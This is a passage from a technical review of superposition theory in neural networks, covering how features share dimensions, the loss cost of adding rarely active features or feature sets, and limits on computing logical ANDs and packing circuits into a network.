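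Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features, widths from 16 to 512 and sparsity from 0 to 99%. The total capacity came close to its cap of m, the number of dimensions, throughout. In narrow layers this is weak evidence for an effect of training, because n random directions already have a total capacity of about mn/(m + n). For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is 99.6% of the cap. For 1,024 in 512 dimensions it is only two thirds, so the wide networks do show an effect of training. The features also separated less cleanly into groups when they were very rare, which is the condition most relevant to large models. Ivanov and colleagues have tested whether the total reaches the cap only in toy models, where it did.

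### Who gets the capacity

If capacity has a fixed total, training has to divide it up. Scherlis and colleagues treat this as a budgeting problem. A feature's marginal benefit is the amount by which the loss would fall per unit of extra capacity for that feature. When the loss is as low as possible, there is a common level, which one can think of as the price of capacity, such that:

- features that share space all have a marginal benefit equal to the price;
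- features with a dedicated dimension have a marginal benefit at or above it;
- dropped features have a marginal benefit at or below it.

If two features that share dimensions had different marginal benefits, moving a little capacity from the feature with the lower benefit to the one with the higher benefit would reduce the loss, so the allocation wouldn't be optimal. This argument assumes only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that, for every allocation within the limits, some arrangement of directions achieves it. It doesn't depend on the particular formula for Cᵢ.

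This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that features compete for shared space, meaning that giving one feature more capacity makes others worse. Suppose all capacity is in use and its marginal value, the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity, is above zero. A new feature must then take capacity from existing ones, and if it takes a small amount c, their combined loss rises by about c times the marginal value. But the rule doesn't determine how large the marginal value is. It is zero for two features that never fire together, because they can point in opposite directions along one dimension with zero loss. The rule therefore shows that features compete whenever extra capacity would reduce loss, but adding a feature may still raise the others' loss very little.

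Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal benefit of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. With diminishing returns, the first part of a dimension helps a feature more than the last part, so it makes sense to spread capacity across features. With increasing returns, giving two features half a dimension each is worse than giving one of them a full dimension and the other nothing, so the best allocation gives each feature either a full dimension or none.

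### The fourth-moment threshold

Scherlis and colleagues calculate the returns for a model that computes a function instead of reconstructing its input. The target is a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each of the m neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the results. Squaring a sum also produces products such as f₁f₂, which are interference because the target doesn't contain them.

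The features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Their fourth moment κ, the average of fᵢ⁴, measures how much they concentrate their variance in rare, large values. The expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first term penalises wrong coefficients on the true squares, and the second penalises the spurious products. As κ grows, getting the squares right matters more relative to avoiding the products, which favours sharing dimensions.

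The threshold is κ = 3, the value for a normal distribution. Above it, returns are diminishing and features of intermediate importance share. At or below it, the m most important features get a full dimension each and the others get none. If a feature is off with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed around zero, κ is 1.8/p, so sharing begins when p falls below 0.6. The formulas also give the share of a feature's own loss that a given capacity removes, compared with dropping it:

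| Capacity | p = 1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 10% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 25% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For features that fire on 1% of inputs, a tenth of a dimension is almost as good as a whole one.

Features still compete for capacity. If six features of importance 1 share three neurons at p = 0.1, each gets half a dimension and incurs about 11% of the loss it would have if the network dropped it. If the importance of one feature doubles, its capacity rises to 0.95, the capacity of each of the other five falls to 0.41, and their losses rise to about 15% of what they would be if dropped. With the other five kept at importance 1, the sixth feature gets its own neuron if its importance exceeds 2.1 and no capacity if its importance is below 0.18. At p = 0.01, the lower threshold drops to 0.018,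 while the upper one rises only to about 2.5.

These numbers may not hold for other networks. The model fixes every feature's variance at 1, so a rarer feature has larger values when it fires and matters just as much overall. In real data, a rarer feature may matter less. The formulas also assume that all features have the same κ, so they don't cover a single rare feature added to a set of common ones.

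Another problem is that the quadratic loss depends only on the squares of the overlaps, while a ReLU's output also depends on their signs. Two features that share one dimension each have a capacity of one half whether their directions are opposite or identical, but a ReLU can separate them only if they are opposite. The general rule avoids this problem by comparing only the best arrangement for each allocation.

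The ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues also divides capacity less smoothly. Its small groups each occupy a whole number of dimensions, and capacity stays near one half over a large part of the phase diagram. The argument about how training allocates capacity relies on small trades between features, which may not be possible there. Scherlis and colleagues also report that in the ReLU model with six features in three dimensions, a feature can share dimensions even when it is orders of magnitude more important than any other. This never happens in their own model.

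### Features that fire together

All of this assumes that features fire independently, but features of real text don't. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tend to give opposite directions to features that never occur together, because the overlap then adds no error. Features that always fire together usually get orthogonal directions. If there isn't room for that, the networks place the directions close together, so that any interference is positive. If there is even less room, they merge the two features into one direction that represents their sum, and lose the difference between them.

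In a larger network with two sets of co-occurring features, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal even though the layer as a whole was in superposition. Most of the overlap was between features from different sets, which rarely fire together. If this also happens in large models, a rarely active set of features could overlap heavily with the rest of the layer while the features within it barely interfere with one another.

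Interference can help when features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value f and the layer has one dimension. If both features have direction 1/√2, the activation is √2·f, and reading along either direction gives f. Half of that reading comes from the feature itself and half from interference.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* extends this to real word statistics. Prieto and colleagues trained the ReLU model to compress records of which common words, out of 10,000, appear in each Wikipedia passage. "December" contributes to the value read out for "Christmas". The twelve months form a circle, with seasonal words near their associated months. If a passage mentions every month, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel.

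This kind of overlap works when a few patterns account for most of the variation in the features. If m patterns account for all of it, a linear readout from m dimensions can be exact, and the interference on each feature is proportional to the feature's own value. Real word counts meet this condition only approximately, so the ReLU still has to remove some false readings.

Whether training finds such an arrangement depends on the width and on weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. In an artificial example with 12 features whose correlations form a cycle, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions it arranged them in opposed pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. In the word model, related words formed clear clusters at width 200 and weaker ones at width 800, but adding weight decay at width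 800 brought the clusters back. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. Filtering out interference requires each feature's direction to have length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about n, whereas using shared patterns requires a total of only m.

Researchers also train language models with weight decay and have found similar clusters and circles in them. This makes the explanation plausible for large models, though compressing word lists is a much simpler task than modeling language. If the explanation is right, the capacity a new feature needs depends on which other features it occurs with as well as on how rare it is, and one that existing features largely predict needs little.

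### Sharing by accident

Features can also share neurons when the network has plenty of them, because of the random initialisation mentioned earlier. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network with at least as many neurons as features. At the start of training, the random weights connect each feature a little more strongly to one neuron than to the others. A penalty on activations then strengthens that connection and removes the weaker ones. If two features start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, they can end up sharing it.

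With n features and m neurons, the expected number of such accidents is about n²/(4m). There are roughly n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair has the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. About half of the pairs that share a neuron have opposite signs, which a ReLU can separate, so training puts no pressure on either feature to move. For 256 features, this predicts 64 shared neurons at a width of 256 and four at a width of 4,096, and the experimental results were close to these numbers.

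Each training input in this setup contained only one feature, so features that used opposite directions of the same neuron never interfered with each other. If they had often appeared together, training might have given them separate dimensions. Overlapping directions alone don't prove that two features were competing for limited dimensions. That requires evidence about the loss, such as the network recovering one feature more accurately when it no longer has to represent the other.

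## What does one more rarely active feature cost?

The allocation rule implies that features sharing space compete, but we can't infer from it how much adding a feature degrades the others. One way to find out is to calculate the total loss of a network with n features and see how much it rises when n increases by one. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore derive a formula for this loss in Elhage and colleagues' ReLU network when features far outnumber dimensions.

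### When a network represents every feature

Guo and colleagues made all features equally important and, in their basic setup, equally rare. Each feature is active independently with probability p. Its value when active is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, so it has mean 1 and variance σ² = 1/3. The average number of active features is Ē = np, which replaces k in the earlier calculations. The networks had up to 65,536 features and widths from 10 to 16,384. They were trained on fresh random inputs at every step, without weight decay.

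With 10,000 features and Ē = 50, the narrow networks split their features into two groups, even though all features had the same statistics. The represented features had directions of length about 1, while the rest had lengths close to 0. The represented group grew steadily with width until it included every feature, at what is called the critical width. Narrow networks still represented more features than they had dimensions, so they used superposition even when they represented only some of the features. The loss fell slowly with width below the critical width and roughly in proportion to 1/m above it.

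The transition comes from a choice between two errors. If the network drops a feature and guesses its average value, the expected squared error is p(1 + σ²) − p², or about 4p/3 for a rare feature, at any width. If the network represents the feature, the error comes from crosstalk, which grows with Ē and shrinks as m grows. The two errors are comparable at a width of order Ē log(n/Ē). When Guo and colleagues divided the widths of their networks by this expression, the transitions for different values of Ē lined up. This expression has the same form as the compressed-sensing width, k log(n/k), although these networks use only a threshold to read their features.

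### From crosstalk to loss

The derivation treats crosstalk as random noise with a normal distribution. The running example has m = 4,096, n = 1,000,000 and Ē = 50, so p is 5 in 100,000.

1. **The size of the crosstalk.** Two directions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, and the mean square of an active value is 1 + σ². With Ē features active, the crosstalk on any reading has variance V = Ē(1 + σ²)/m. In the example V is 0.0163, so the standard deviation is 0.128.

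2. **Silent features.** A ReLU alone would remove only the negative half of the crosstalk, leaving an average squared error of V/2 for each silent feature. Over almost a million silent features this adds up to about 8,100, while dropping every feature would cost only 67. The network therefore needs a negative bias, which acts as a threshold t. If t is β standard deviations of the crosstalk, the error that gets through shrinks roughly as exp(−β²/2).

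3. **Active features.** The threshold also lowers the readings of active features by t. The network can compensate by making its directions longer, which multiplies all readings by a common factor. If every active value were 1, a suitable factor would undo the shift completely. When the values vary, even the best factor leaves a mean squared error of t²σ²/(1 + σ²), a quarter of t² here.

4. **The balance.** The threshold reduces error on nearly all inputs, when the feature is silent, and adds error only on the fraction p when it fires. For rare features it therefore pays to raise β until exp(−β²/2) is about as small as p, which gives β² ≈ 2 ln(1/p) = 2 ln(n/Ē). The logarithm is natural because it comes from the tail of a normal distribution.

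5. **The total.** A feature's error is then mostly p × t²σ²/(1 + σ²), with t² = 2V ln(n/Ē). Substituting V and adding up all n features gives

total loss ≈ (2σ²Ē²/m) ln(n/Ē).

Ē is squared because each of about Ē active features receives crosstalk from about Ē others. In the example, the total is 4.0, which is 6% of the 67 that would result if the network dropped every feature.

The formula describes a limit in which Ē is much larger than 1, m much larger than Ē, and n much larger than m. The example fits this reasonably well, since each number is at least 50 times the previous one. But the logarithm is only 9.9, so the last steps of the derivation are rough. Minimising the loss numerically for these sizes, with the number and values of the active features varying from input to input, gives a total of about 4.9 and a threshold of 0.50, compared with 0.57 from the formula. Assuming that crosstalk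 is normally distributed can cause an error in the other direction. Guo and colleagues found that training makes large positive crosstalk rarer than it would be under a normal distribution, so their networks did slightly better than predicted. That advantage disappears as m/n gets small, and here m/n is only 0.4%.

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, had already derived the same scaling for a version with separate matrices for compression and readout. They also built artificial weights from a regular mathematical pattern, and the loss matched that of trained networks. This suggests the loss depends on overall statistics, such as the typical size of the overlaps, rather than on the details of individual weights. Their lower bound shows that replacing the ReLU with any other function applied to each reading separately can't improve the scaling by more than logarithmic factors.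 Most of the remaining error comes from errors in the estimated values of active features, with far less from mistakes about which features are active.

### One more average feature

Guo and colleagues don't calculate how much loss one more feature adds in a particular layer, so the numbers from here on come from applying their formula. If p and m stay fixed, Ē is proportional to n and the total loss is proportional to n². Adding a feature therefore raises the total loss by 2/n of its current value, which is twice the average loss per feature. In the example, this increase is 0.000008.

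Half of the increase, 0.000004, is error in the new feature's own readings. The other half is error in the existing features' readings, because the new feature adds crosstalk to them whenever it fires. Spread over a million features, that half averages 0.000000000004 each. Leaving the new feature out would cause an increase of 0.000067, about eight times as large.

The new feature can't avoid overlapping with the others. Guo and colleagues found that when they forced all directions to have the same length, training spread them almost perfectly evenly. If the directions are spread evenly, the matrix F = WWᵀ is n/m times the identity. The squared overlaps of any new unit direction w with the existing ones then add up to wᵀFw = n/m, or 244, whichever way w points. These overlaps nevertheless add little to the loss, because each is small and the thresholds remove most of their effect.

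The loss added per feature grows as features accumulate. A second million features with the same firing rate would raise Ē to 100 and the total loss from 4.0 to about 16, so the second million would add three times as much loss as the first. Ignoring the second million would still be much worse, with a loss of 67. If the second million fired a hundred times less often, Ē would rise only to 50.5, and the error on the existing features would increase by about 1%.

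### A feature rarer than the rest

The same method works for a feature with a different firing rate q, if its crosstalk is typical and it has its own threshold. Its two costs are then

- harm to others: (2σ²qĒ/m) ln(1/p)
- error in its own readings: (2σ²qĒ/m) ln(1/q)

The harm is proportional to q because the feature disturbs the others only when it fires. The error in its own readings falls slightly more slowly than q. The feature is silent on a larger fraction of inputs, so it needs a higher threshold to suppress false readings, and the higher threshold distorts its true values more. Dividing all costs by q gives the squared error per firing:

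| Firing rate | Threshold | Error in its own reading | Harm to others | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100,000 (average) | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.33 |
| 1 in a million | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.33 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.33 |

By this estimate, even a feature that fires once in a billion inputs is worth representing, and its total contribution to the loss is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The estimate gets rougher as the threshold approaches typical active values. At a threshold of 0.82, the network would miss many of the weaker firings.

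The rare feature needs its own threshold. At 0.50, the threshold that suits an average feature, crosstalk would cause false readings of the rare feature, adding about 0.0000005 to the loss however seldom the feature fired. For a feature rarer than about one in 2.5 million, these false readings would outweigh the benefit of representing it.

To test unequal rates, Guo and colleagues made the i-th most common feature fire at a rate proportional to 1/i^ε. In a network where the most common feature fired about five times as often as the average, common features took up more of the layer's dimensions and received less crosstalk than rarer ones, which also had more negative biases. The loss was lower than with equal rates, so the formula, which ignores this adjustment, overestimates the total. But the critical width was higher, because a network that can't represent every feature leaves out the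 rarest first.

Features split clearly into represented and missing ones only for ε up to about 1. At ε = 2, the lengths of the directions varied continuously. Word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. If the features of language are distributed similarly, they are near the edge of the range where the theory applies.

The dependence on width seems more robust than the split. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the same artificial data and controlled superposition through weight decay. When their networks represented every feature, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m for many frequency distributions, though very steep distributions gave a different exponent. They also report signs that language models are in this regime. When their own networks represented only the common features, the loss was close to 4/3 times the summed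 firing rates of the missing ones.

### A set that fires together

A new skill would probably bring many features that fire on the same inputs, which makes averages misleading. Fifty features that each fire independently on one input in a million rarely coincide, so they add almost nothing to the crosstalk on any single input. If they always fire together, they double the number of active features on the inputs where they occur.

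Doubling the number of active features raises the typical crosstalk by only about 40%, but the error grows much faster because the thresholds suit ordinary inputs. In the running example, the threshold of 0.50 is 3.9 standard deviations of the crosstalk on an ordinary input. With twice as many active features, it is only 2.8 standard deviations, and the number of false readings per input rises from about 90 to about 3,000.

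The table gives estimates of the total squared error on one input where the set fires alongside the usual 50 active features. The estimates assume that the set's directions are random, that existing features keep their usual thresholds, and that the set fires on one input in a million.

| Features in the set | Harm to others by the average formula | Harm to others with fixed thresholds | Error in the set's own readings | Cost of ignoring the set |
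|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 13 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 39 | 8 | 67 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 280 | 18 | 133 |

For a set of ten features, the average formula's estimate is too low by less than a factor of two. For fifty, it is too low by a factor of ten, and representing the set is only moderately better than ignoring it. For a hundred, representing the set in this way is worse than leaving it out. The exact numbers depend on the threshold, but the harm grows much faster than the size of the set at any threshold.

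The set still adds very little to the training loss because it fires so rarely. At one input in a million, representing the set of fifty adds about 0.00005 to a total of between 4 and 5, or roughly one part in 100,000. For the same reason, there is little pressure during training to raise the thresholds of existing features to protect them on these inputs. Raising all of them by just 0.02 would add about 0.1 to the average loss, roughly 2,000 times as much as the set adds. A new set of features can therefore add very little to the average loss and still damage many readings on the inputs where it fires.

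Guo and colleagues found a related effect when they kept the average number of active features at 20 but made the number vary more from input to input. In networks that represented every feature, the loss rose roughly in proportion to the variance while the variance was small, and the critical width also rose. However, the features active on an input with many active features were selected at random each time, so the experiment doesn't test a fixed set of features.

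The average-case guarantee in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* requires features to fire independently, so it doesn't cover a fixed set, and only the stricter worst-case condition applies. For k active features and directions of length 1, this condition requires that, for every feature, the k largest positive overlaps and the magnitudes of the k − 1 most negative ones add up to less than 1. The positive overlaps determine how high a silent feature's reading can rise, and the negative ones determine how far an active feature's reading can fall. The condition is stricter than necessary for one known set, because only the overlaps with that set's directions matter.

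Training might find a better arrangement than random directions. The constructive interference described in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* could help if the values of the set's features partly predict one another. If the features always rise and fall together, a single direction can represent them all, and the set uses about as much capacity as one feature. The table is most relevant to a set whose features have to be read separately.

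A readout that adapts to the level of activity would also avoid most of the harm. With thresholds suited to 100 active features, the formula gives an error of about 15 on these inputs, compared with about 50 at the usual thresholds. The ReLU network can't adapt because its thresholds are fixed. Transformers rescale each activation vector to a standard length before the next computation. This might have a similar effect, since the vector is longer when more features are active.

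### Near and below the critical width

Comparing the loss of an average feature with the cost of dropping it would put the critical width where the two are equal. As Guo and colleagues point out, the true critical width is twice that, because representing one more feature also harms the others. Their estimate is

m* = (4σ²/(1 + σ²)) Ē ln(n/Ē),

which for σ² = 1/3 is simply Ē ln(n/Ē). In the running example this is about 495. Above the critical width, the cost of representing one more average feature, as a fraction of the cost of ignoring it, is m*/m. The fraction is 12% at a width of 4,096 and 50% at a width of 1,000, and it reaches 100% at the critical width.

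Below the critical width, the formula implies that the network represents a fraction m/m* of its features. At a width of 256, for example, it would represent about 520,000 of the million. One more average feature then adds 0.000067 to the loss, whether the network leaves it out, represents it in place of an equally common feature, or represents it without dropping another. In the first two cases, the added loss comes from ignoring one feature. In the third, the extra crosstalk cancels the whole benefit of representing the new feature. When features are active at different rates, a new feature that is more common than the rarest represented ones will tend to displace some of them, while a rarer one will tend to be left out.

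The number of features at which this happens depends on their firing rate. In the layer of width 4,096, features as common as those in the example would reach the limit at about 8 million. If they were ten times rarer, they would reach it at about 67 million.

These limits are only approximate. With 10,000 features and Ē = 50, the formula gives a critical width of 265, while Guo and colleagues treat networks of width 350 and above as fully representing their features. The formula also implies that the critical width rises with the variance of active values, but in their experiments it fell. A numerical version of the theory predicts this decrease correctly, so the error seems to come from the approximations behind the simple formula. The ratio of represented features to dimensions also peaked near the transition, whereas the formula implies that it is constant below the critical width.

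*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) provides some evidence from a language model. Distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the student is too narrow, its loss should level off at a floor because it has no room for some of the teacher's features. In 48 small artificial setups, the predicted and measured floors had a correlation of 0.93.

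A formula with one part that depends on width and one that doesn't accounted for 99.3% of the variation in the floor for students of the language model Pythia-410M. Linear probes showed that broad concepts survived in the narrow students, and Sarkar and Deka attribute the floor to the combined loss of many finer features. This fits the prediction that a layer drops features when it lacks space. However, the evidence concerns students much narrower than their teacher, and the features came from a sparse autoencoder, so their true number is unknown.

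### What the calculation assumes

The assumption that features are independent is the most likely to fail. Correlated features can help one another or cause bursts of crosstalk, so it isn't clear whether the formula's estimate is too high or too low for real text.

The error added by one more feature also depends on the readout. The figure of 0.000008 applies to a readout that takes one weighted sum per feature and thresholds it. In the running example, the layer is about eight times wider than compressed sensing requires, so an optimisation procedure could in principle recover typical sparse inputs exactly, and one more feature would then add no error.

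The loss is the squared error in feature values, with every feature equally important. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and a small error in a feature's value may have no effect on the prediction or may change it completely. Liu and colleagues argue that a language model's prediction loss scales with width in the same way as squared error. Even so, an increase of 0.000008 in this model's loss can't be converted into an increase in a language model's loss.

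Unlimited data is another idealisation. In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues trained their networks on 10,000 fresh inputs at each of 30,000 steps, 300 million in total. A feature that fires once in a billion inputs would probably never have appeared, so the networks couldn't have learned it even if representing it would lower the loss.

Finally, the network only stores feature values and reads them back. It receives every feature ready-made, so it doesn't have to compute "this text is in French" from the words on the page or use the result. The calculation therefore covers only the space one more feature takes up in one layer, and leaves out the weights needed to detect the feature and act on it.

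## Can a network compute more features than it has parameters?

A network can compute more features than it has parameters if the features all follow one rule, but not if each feature is chosen independently. Each independently chosen feature takes up some of the parameters, no matter how rarely it fires.

### Weights that toy models add for free

Each new feature adds m weights and a bias to the ReLU network in *Emergent phases of superposition*. With m = 4,096 dimensions and n = 1,000,000 features, there are 244 features per dimension but 4,097 parameters per feature. Adding one more average feature raised the loss by only 0.000008, but it also added 4,097 parameters.

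The designers of a language model choose its number of parameters before training. Its layers map one activation vector to the next, without reading out every feature separately. A matrix that maps 4,096 dimensions to 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, so if it had to handle a million features, it would have about 17 weights for each.

A real layer also has to turn old features into new ones, for example by combining "this text is in French" and "this text is a recipe" into "this text is a French recipe". Researchers use the term "computation in superposition" for a layer that computes more of these non-linear functions than it has neurons. Most of the theory studies layers that compute logical ANDs of features that are either on or off, where an AND is on only when both inputs are on.

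### Every pairwise AND from random connections

One neuron can compute the AND of two on-off features as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1). With one neuron per pair, n features would need n(n − 1)/2 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show that a layer can manage with far fewer if at most k inputs are on at once:

1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, each with weight 1.
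2. Each neuron has a bias of −1. It outputs zero if none or one of its inputs is on, 1 if two are on, 2 if three are on, and so on.
3. To read the AND of inputs A and B, average the outputs of all the neurons that happen to read both.

For example, if a network has 100,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each input with probability 10%, any two inputs share about 100 neurons. The table gives the average reading for "A and B", where C and D are any two other inputs.

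| Inputs that are on | Reading for "A and B" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | All the shared neurons receive two active inputs |
| A, B and C | 1.1 | A tenth of the shared neurons also read C |
| A and C | 0.1 | Only a tenth of the shared neurons read C |
| C and D | 0.01 | Only a hundredth of the shared neurons read both C and D |

With a threshold of one half and at most two inputs on, a random choice of connections has a better than 99% chance of giving the right answer for every pair, whichever inputs are on. The layer therefore computes about 5 billion ANDs with 10,000 neurons. It has a billion possible connections and uses about 100 million of them, so it computes more ANDs than it has parameters.

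The errors grow with the number of active inputs. If A is on together with five inputs other than B, the reading for "A and B" averages 0.5, and the threshold no longer works. Using more neurons that each read fewer inputs reduces the errors. Hänni and colleagues connect each input to each neuron with a probability of about (log n)²/√m, so the error shrinks roughly as 1/√m. For fixed k, they show that a width of order (log n)⁸/ε² keeps every reading within ε of the correct value. Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the formula describes how the width grows, not how wide a practical network should be.

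In this example, each input arrives on its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer has to recover them first, and the crosstalk between them adds to the error. Hänni and colleagues find that a width of about √n is then enough, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε. At that width, an m × m weight matrix has about n weights, yet all of the roughly n²/2 ANDs can be read from the result.

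Computing over many layers is harder because errors accumulate. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate between computing layers and error-correcting layers, which round the features back towards 0 and 1. They estimate that a network of width m can then emulate a logical circuit with about m^1.5 features per layer, or about 260,000 at m = 4,096, ignoring logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this is only a proof sketch.

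### What the readouts cost

The 5 billion ANDs in the example exist only in the sense that a suitable readout could recover each one. Each readout has 10,000 weights, about 100 of them non-zero, so the readouts for all the ANDs would need about 500 billion non-zero weights. That is 5,000 times the number of connections that compute the ANDs. A later layer can use a particular AND only if its own weights read it out, so the number of ANDs the network can use separately depends on its remaining parameters.

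A successful readout is weak evidence that a network has learned to compute a feature. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND. If a probe finds "French and recipe" in a language model's activations, a later layer may use that information, or the information may be only a by-product.

A small width doesn't answer the question either. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that 2k coordinates can carry all pairwise ANDs if the code doesn't have to be a linear dictionary and each AND has its own threshold unit. For k = 50 that is only 100 coordinates, but the network still needs as many threshold units as there are ANDs.

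A low average error can be similarly misleading. In the example above, when two inputs are on, a network that always answers "off" gets only one AND in 5 billion wrong, but it makes that error on every such input. *The Ball and the Box* gives a case where the expected fraction of errors is below 10⁻²¹ but the layer still fails on most inputs.

### Counting the functions a network must be able to compute

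*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to derive a minimum number of parameters. Suppose a single architecture must be able to compute any function in some family, depending on how its parameters are set. Each function needs a different setting, and B bits allow only 2ᴮ settings, so a family of F functions needs about log₂ F bits. Almost every function in the family needs that many.

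One family consists of permutations. The network receives n′ features and must rearrange them into a given order. There are n′! possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂(n′!) bits, which grows as n′ log n′. For a million features, that is 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 per feature. A list of countries and their capitals is similar, because no rule determines which capital belongs to which country and the network has to store each pairing.

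The argument for ANDs is almost the same. For n′ fixed pairs of inputs, the family contains one function for each order in which their ANDs can appear at the output. Running the network n′ times, each time with only one of the pairs switched on, reveals the order. The bound therefore holds even if only two inputs are ever on at once, and it doesn't depend on the network's shape or activation function.

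The bound still holds, at a lower value, if the network may make mistakes. If it may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, Adler and Shavit restrict the family to functions that differ from one another on more than 2ε of them. The network's answers, mistakes included, are then closer to the right function than to any other in the family, as in an error-correcting code. For permutations this leaves ((1 − 2ε)n′)! functions. With a million features and ε = 10%, the minimum falls from 18.5 million bits to 14.5 million.

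To express this in terms of neurons, suppose the network has a fixed number of layers with m × m weights each, and each weight holds a fixed number of bits. Then m² must be at least of order n′ log n′, so the number of features is at most of order m²/log m. For m = 4,096, that is about 1.4 million, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers and the number of bits per weight. By contrast, the number of features a layer can store for a fixed k grows exponentially with m.

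Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit. It computes any chosen list of n′ ANDs without error, using about √n′ log n′ neurons and n′(log n′)² parameters. For inputs that take part in few ANDs, it gives each AND its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and routes both inputs there. The construction assumes that at most two inputs are active, and handling k active inputs multiplies the width by about k2ᵏ log n. At k = 50, k2ᵏ is more than 10¹⁶, so the construction doesn't show that a layer with as many active inputs as the running example could come near the limit.

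### Why there is no conflict

The construction by Hänni and colleagues is consistent with the limit because the layer computes only one function, the ANDs of all pairs, and its parameters don't have to encode which AND goes where. Specifying an order for 5 billion ANDs takes about 150 billion bits, while the layer in the example above has a billion on-off connections, which can hold at most a billion bits. The order is specified in the readouts, which the layer's parameter count doesn't include.

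If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the counting argument depends on how many different sets of ANDs the network might have to compute. Only one set contains every pair, so the argument gives a minimum of zero for that task. If the network must instead be able to compute any million of the roughly 500 billion possible pairs of a million inputs, specifying the set takes about 20 bits per AND. For the unordered task with errors, Adler and Shavit prove a weaker minimum, proportional to n′ without the logarithm.

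Adler and Shavit say that their theorem gives no minimum for any particular function. The same is true of data compression, where most long files can't be shortened but a file of a billion zeros can. A trained language model is a single function, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it. They answer that the bound applies to the architecture before training, which must be able to compute any of a vast number of functions once trained. They suggest that training on differently shuffled versions of a corpus might produce enough different functions to prove a bound for language models, but they leave the proof to future work.

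The interference that a stored feature causes is proportional to how often it fires, but the minimum number of bits needed to specify it doesn't depend on its firing rate. A function that the network uses once in a billion inputs takes as many bits as an equally complex one that it uses on every second input, although the network loses less by leaving the rare one out. If all the parameters are already in use, the network will therefore usually store a common feature that needs 20 bits rather than a rare one that needs the same number. If some parameters are idle, or if the rare feature follows from a rule the network already has, the network may be able to add it while giving up almost nothing.

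### Packing whole networks into one

A new skill probably needs a series of computations, with intermediate results passed from layer to layer. In *Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, Bushnaq and Mendel model each skill as a small neural network, or circuit, and ask how many of these fit into one large network. Each of the T circuits has s parameters, and the large network has to run at most k of them on any one input. This is the closest existing theory to adding a whole set of features that is rarely active.

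Each small network gets a random subspace of the large network's activation space for its inputs and outputs, and the large network runs a copy of each small neuron on several of its own neurons. There are two sources of interference:

- **Read-in interference.** The random subspaces overlap slightly, so each small network also picks up a little of what the other active ones have written.
- **Read-out interference.** Two active small networks may share a neuron, which then gets conflicting inputs and misfires. Averaging over the copies makes this harmless as long as few of them misfire.

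Read-in interference is the larger of the two and sets the limit. To keep it below what the small networks can tolerate, the large network needs about kTs parameters, ignoring logarithms. Bushnaq and Mendel also give an absolute minimum based on information. Unless the small networks have something in common, the large network needs at least as many bits as it takes to specify all of them separately. Superposition lets them share neurons, but it doesn't reduce this total.

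The error calculation for several layers turned out to be wrong, because the noise grew much faster from layer to layer than the post assumed. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, from 2025, fixes this with a different construction. The small networks now have width d, the large one has width m, and both have the same number of layers. Each small neuron runs on a few large neurons, and no two small neurons share more than one. The noise arises in three steps:

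1. Active circuits share some neurons with inactive ones, so part of their signal leaks into them. Each active circuit contributes noise with variance of about d/m, or kd/m in total.
2. An inactive circuit's weights are still in the network. Where they lead to neurons that an active circuit is using, they pass the noise on, again reduced by a factor of about d/m.
3. All T circuits do this, so every active circuit receives noise with variance of about kTd²/m², or a standard deviation of √(kTd²/m²).

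The third step applies from the second layer onwards, and the variance then grows in proportion to the number of layers. Many toy models have only one computing layer, so they don't have this noise, which limits deeper networks.

Each circuit has about d² weights per layer, and the large network has m². The noise variance is therefore k times the circuits' total share of the large network's parameters. The noise stays below the signal only if this share is less than about 1/k, so there can be at most about m²/(kd²) circuits. Keeping the noise low in every circuit on every input lowers the limit to about m²/(k²d²), ignoring logarithms. If the network only stored the circuits' activations, without computing on them, it could again fit exponentially many circuits.

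According to this formula, adding a circuit increases the noise variance in every active circuit by about kd²/m², even if the new circuit never fires. In the storage calculation, by contrast, a feature disturbs others only when it is active. With 1,000 circuits already in place, one more increases the variance by only 0.1%, but a thousand more would double it.

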